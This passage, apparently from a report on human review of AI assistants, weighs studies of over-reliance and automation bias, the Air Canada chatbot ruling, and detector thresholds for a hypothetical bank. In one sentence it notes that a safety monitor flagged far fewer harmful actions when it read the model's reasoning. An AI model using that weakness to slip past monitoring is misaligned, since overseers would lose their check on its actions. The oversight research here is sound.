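Experiments with AI users seldom measure injuries or losses, but they can show whether information makes people reject wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

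| What came with the answer | People who accepted a right answer | People who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The acceptance rates for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Links made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which is what a bank would want. Explanations made people accept more of both, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit.

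With links alone, more than two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. People who opened one rejected the wrong answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. The linked pages were also mostly accurate even when Theta was wrong, whereas a link to an outdated page would confirm the error.

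Evidence on displaying confidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues report that earlier studies found some ways of expressing uncertainty helpful and others not. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. One group received only the advice. The other also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

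The trial tested the general notice and the case ratings together, so it can't separate their effects. The ratings came from three other language models, which in effect acted as a detector. Their ratings went to a person instead of being used to block the advice, so the benefit probably depends on how good the detector is.

Neither experiment tested the familiar notice that AI answers may contain errors. Such a notice appears beside sound and faulty replies alike, so it doesn't help customers tell which replies to check. If it led them to double-check one in ten of the bank's 100,000 monthly replies at random, they would check about 20 of the 200 faulty replies and 9,980 of the sound ones.

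### The Air Canada ruling

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply and booked two flights, and the airline then refused him the reduced fare.

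In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal also rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

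Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the tribunal was realistic about how customers behave, since most people in their experiment never opened a link. But the ruling doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would protect a company. The page with the correct information didn't warn customers about the chatbot, and Air Canada relied on contract terms without producing them. A small-claims decision in one Canadian province also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

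Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been displaying text that an employee had written. If so, restricting it to approved text would not have been enough. The chatbot and the web page also needed to take the rule from the same source, so that one correction would update both.

### How often reviewers catch errors

Human review is often the last layer before an answer or action takes effect, and its miss rate varies widely. Doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty ones on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that most of the doctors in the study missed serious mistakes.

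Human review of medical notes produced by speech recognition was much more successful. *For the record*, a review of such tools, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that a reader can see a garbled word on the page, but has to compare a plausible reply to a patient with the medical record to find what is wrong with it. The paper adds that omissions are particularly hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

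At the medium threshold, the bank's detector would miss 40 of the 200 faulty replies and flag the other 160. If the bank blocked every flagged reply, only the 40 missed faulty replies would reach customers. If reviewers decided instead and wrongly released two-thirds of the 160, about 147 faulty replies would reach customers. However, reviewers could release the 998 sound replies that the detector had flagged. The reviewers' accuracy also determines whether the bank should count an escalation as a catch or a miss when it scores its layers.

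The doctors in that study read unflagged drafts. A flag might make reviewers more alert, but it might also make them less alert when 86 per cent of flags are false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to disregard an automated aid, while overconfidence in the aid leads them to rely on it too much. This over-reliance, known as automation bias, can make people follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the aid did not flag.

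General training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received sound advice from ChatGPT-4o on six cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14.0 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, the average loss on them was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

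A heavy workload probably makes over-reliance worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They explained over-reliance as a problem of how people divide limited attention. The trial with 44 doctors can't show how much time pressure matters, because both groups had the same 75 minutes for the six cases.

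Systems can also create review work that nobody needs. At a large health system in New York, software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80 per cent that staff never answered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that the software's 75 users took up only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. In the studies in *For the record*, editing a draft medical note took 4.5 minutes on average. At that rate, checking all of the bank's replies would take 7,500 hours a month.

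Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result than the model alone, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which doctors used a language model for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Doctors with the model did better than doctors without it in two of the trials, but the combination didn't clearly outperform the model alone in any of them. Reviewers can overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones. The trials measured medical decisions as a whole, so they don't show how often reviewers catch faults.

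### What improves human review

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. At the bank, an employee could work out the correct refund from the ledger before seeing the assistant's proposal. This takes about as long as handling the refund without the assistant, so it makes sense for large or unusual payments but not for every £5 charge.

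Making the answer easier to verify costs less. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. The bank could show the disputed charge and the relevant rule beside each proposed refund. It should be more careful about showing the assistant's explanation of why the refund is right. In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations led participants to accept more wrong answers. Similarly, Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer harmful actions when it could read the model's reasoning.

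Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). Only three explanations in the experiment contained a contradiction, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a program could help reviewers by highlighting contradictions.

None of these methods removes the basic difficulty that *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies, which is how to help people judge a system they know is usually right. A reviewer reading randomly chosen replies from the bank's assistant would find one fault in 500 on average, so approving every reply would be correct 99.8 per cent of the time.

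### The case for information measures

Defenders of training and instructions object that the hierarchy groups very different measures into one weak category. Liberati and colleagues point out that training can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation, and that a measure has to fit its hazard. If staff make mistakes because they don't know a procedure, teaching it may work better than new equipment. *Reducing Needle Stick Injuries in Healthcare Occupations* concluded that both safeguards and training reduce injuries, and that too few studies had combined them.

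Dyreborg and colleagues consider training an essential part of worker safety, but ineffective without other measures. Their best results for safety needles came from workplaces that trained staff before removing the old devices, so the fall in injuries was due to the combination of training and safety needles, not the needles alone.

Informing users can also reduce risks that a maker can't see. The company that supplies the bank's model doesn't know that a branch is about to change its fees, or that an employee has saved a customer's letter in a folder the assistant searches, and no change to the model would reveal either fact. An employee who has been told which folders the assistant reads can keep the letter out of them.

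This is a good reason to treat information as a complement to the other measures, as Article 9(5) of the AI Act does, and not only as a last resort. The argument is much stronger for instructions to the bank's staff than for notices to its customers, because staff can change a permission, correct a document or stop a refund, while a customer warned that answers may be wrong usually cannot tell which ones are.

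The technical controls also depend on such instructions. To set a detector's threshold, the bank needs to know the detector's miss and false-alarm rates, which languages its developer tested it in, and what happens when it times out. The supplier has to provide those facts, but it can't choose the threshold because it doesn't know how much a leaked address or a blocked reply would harm the bank's customers.
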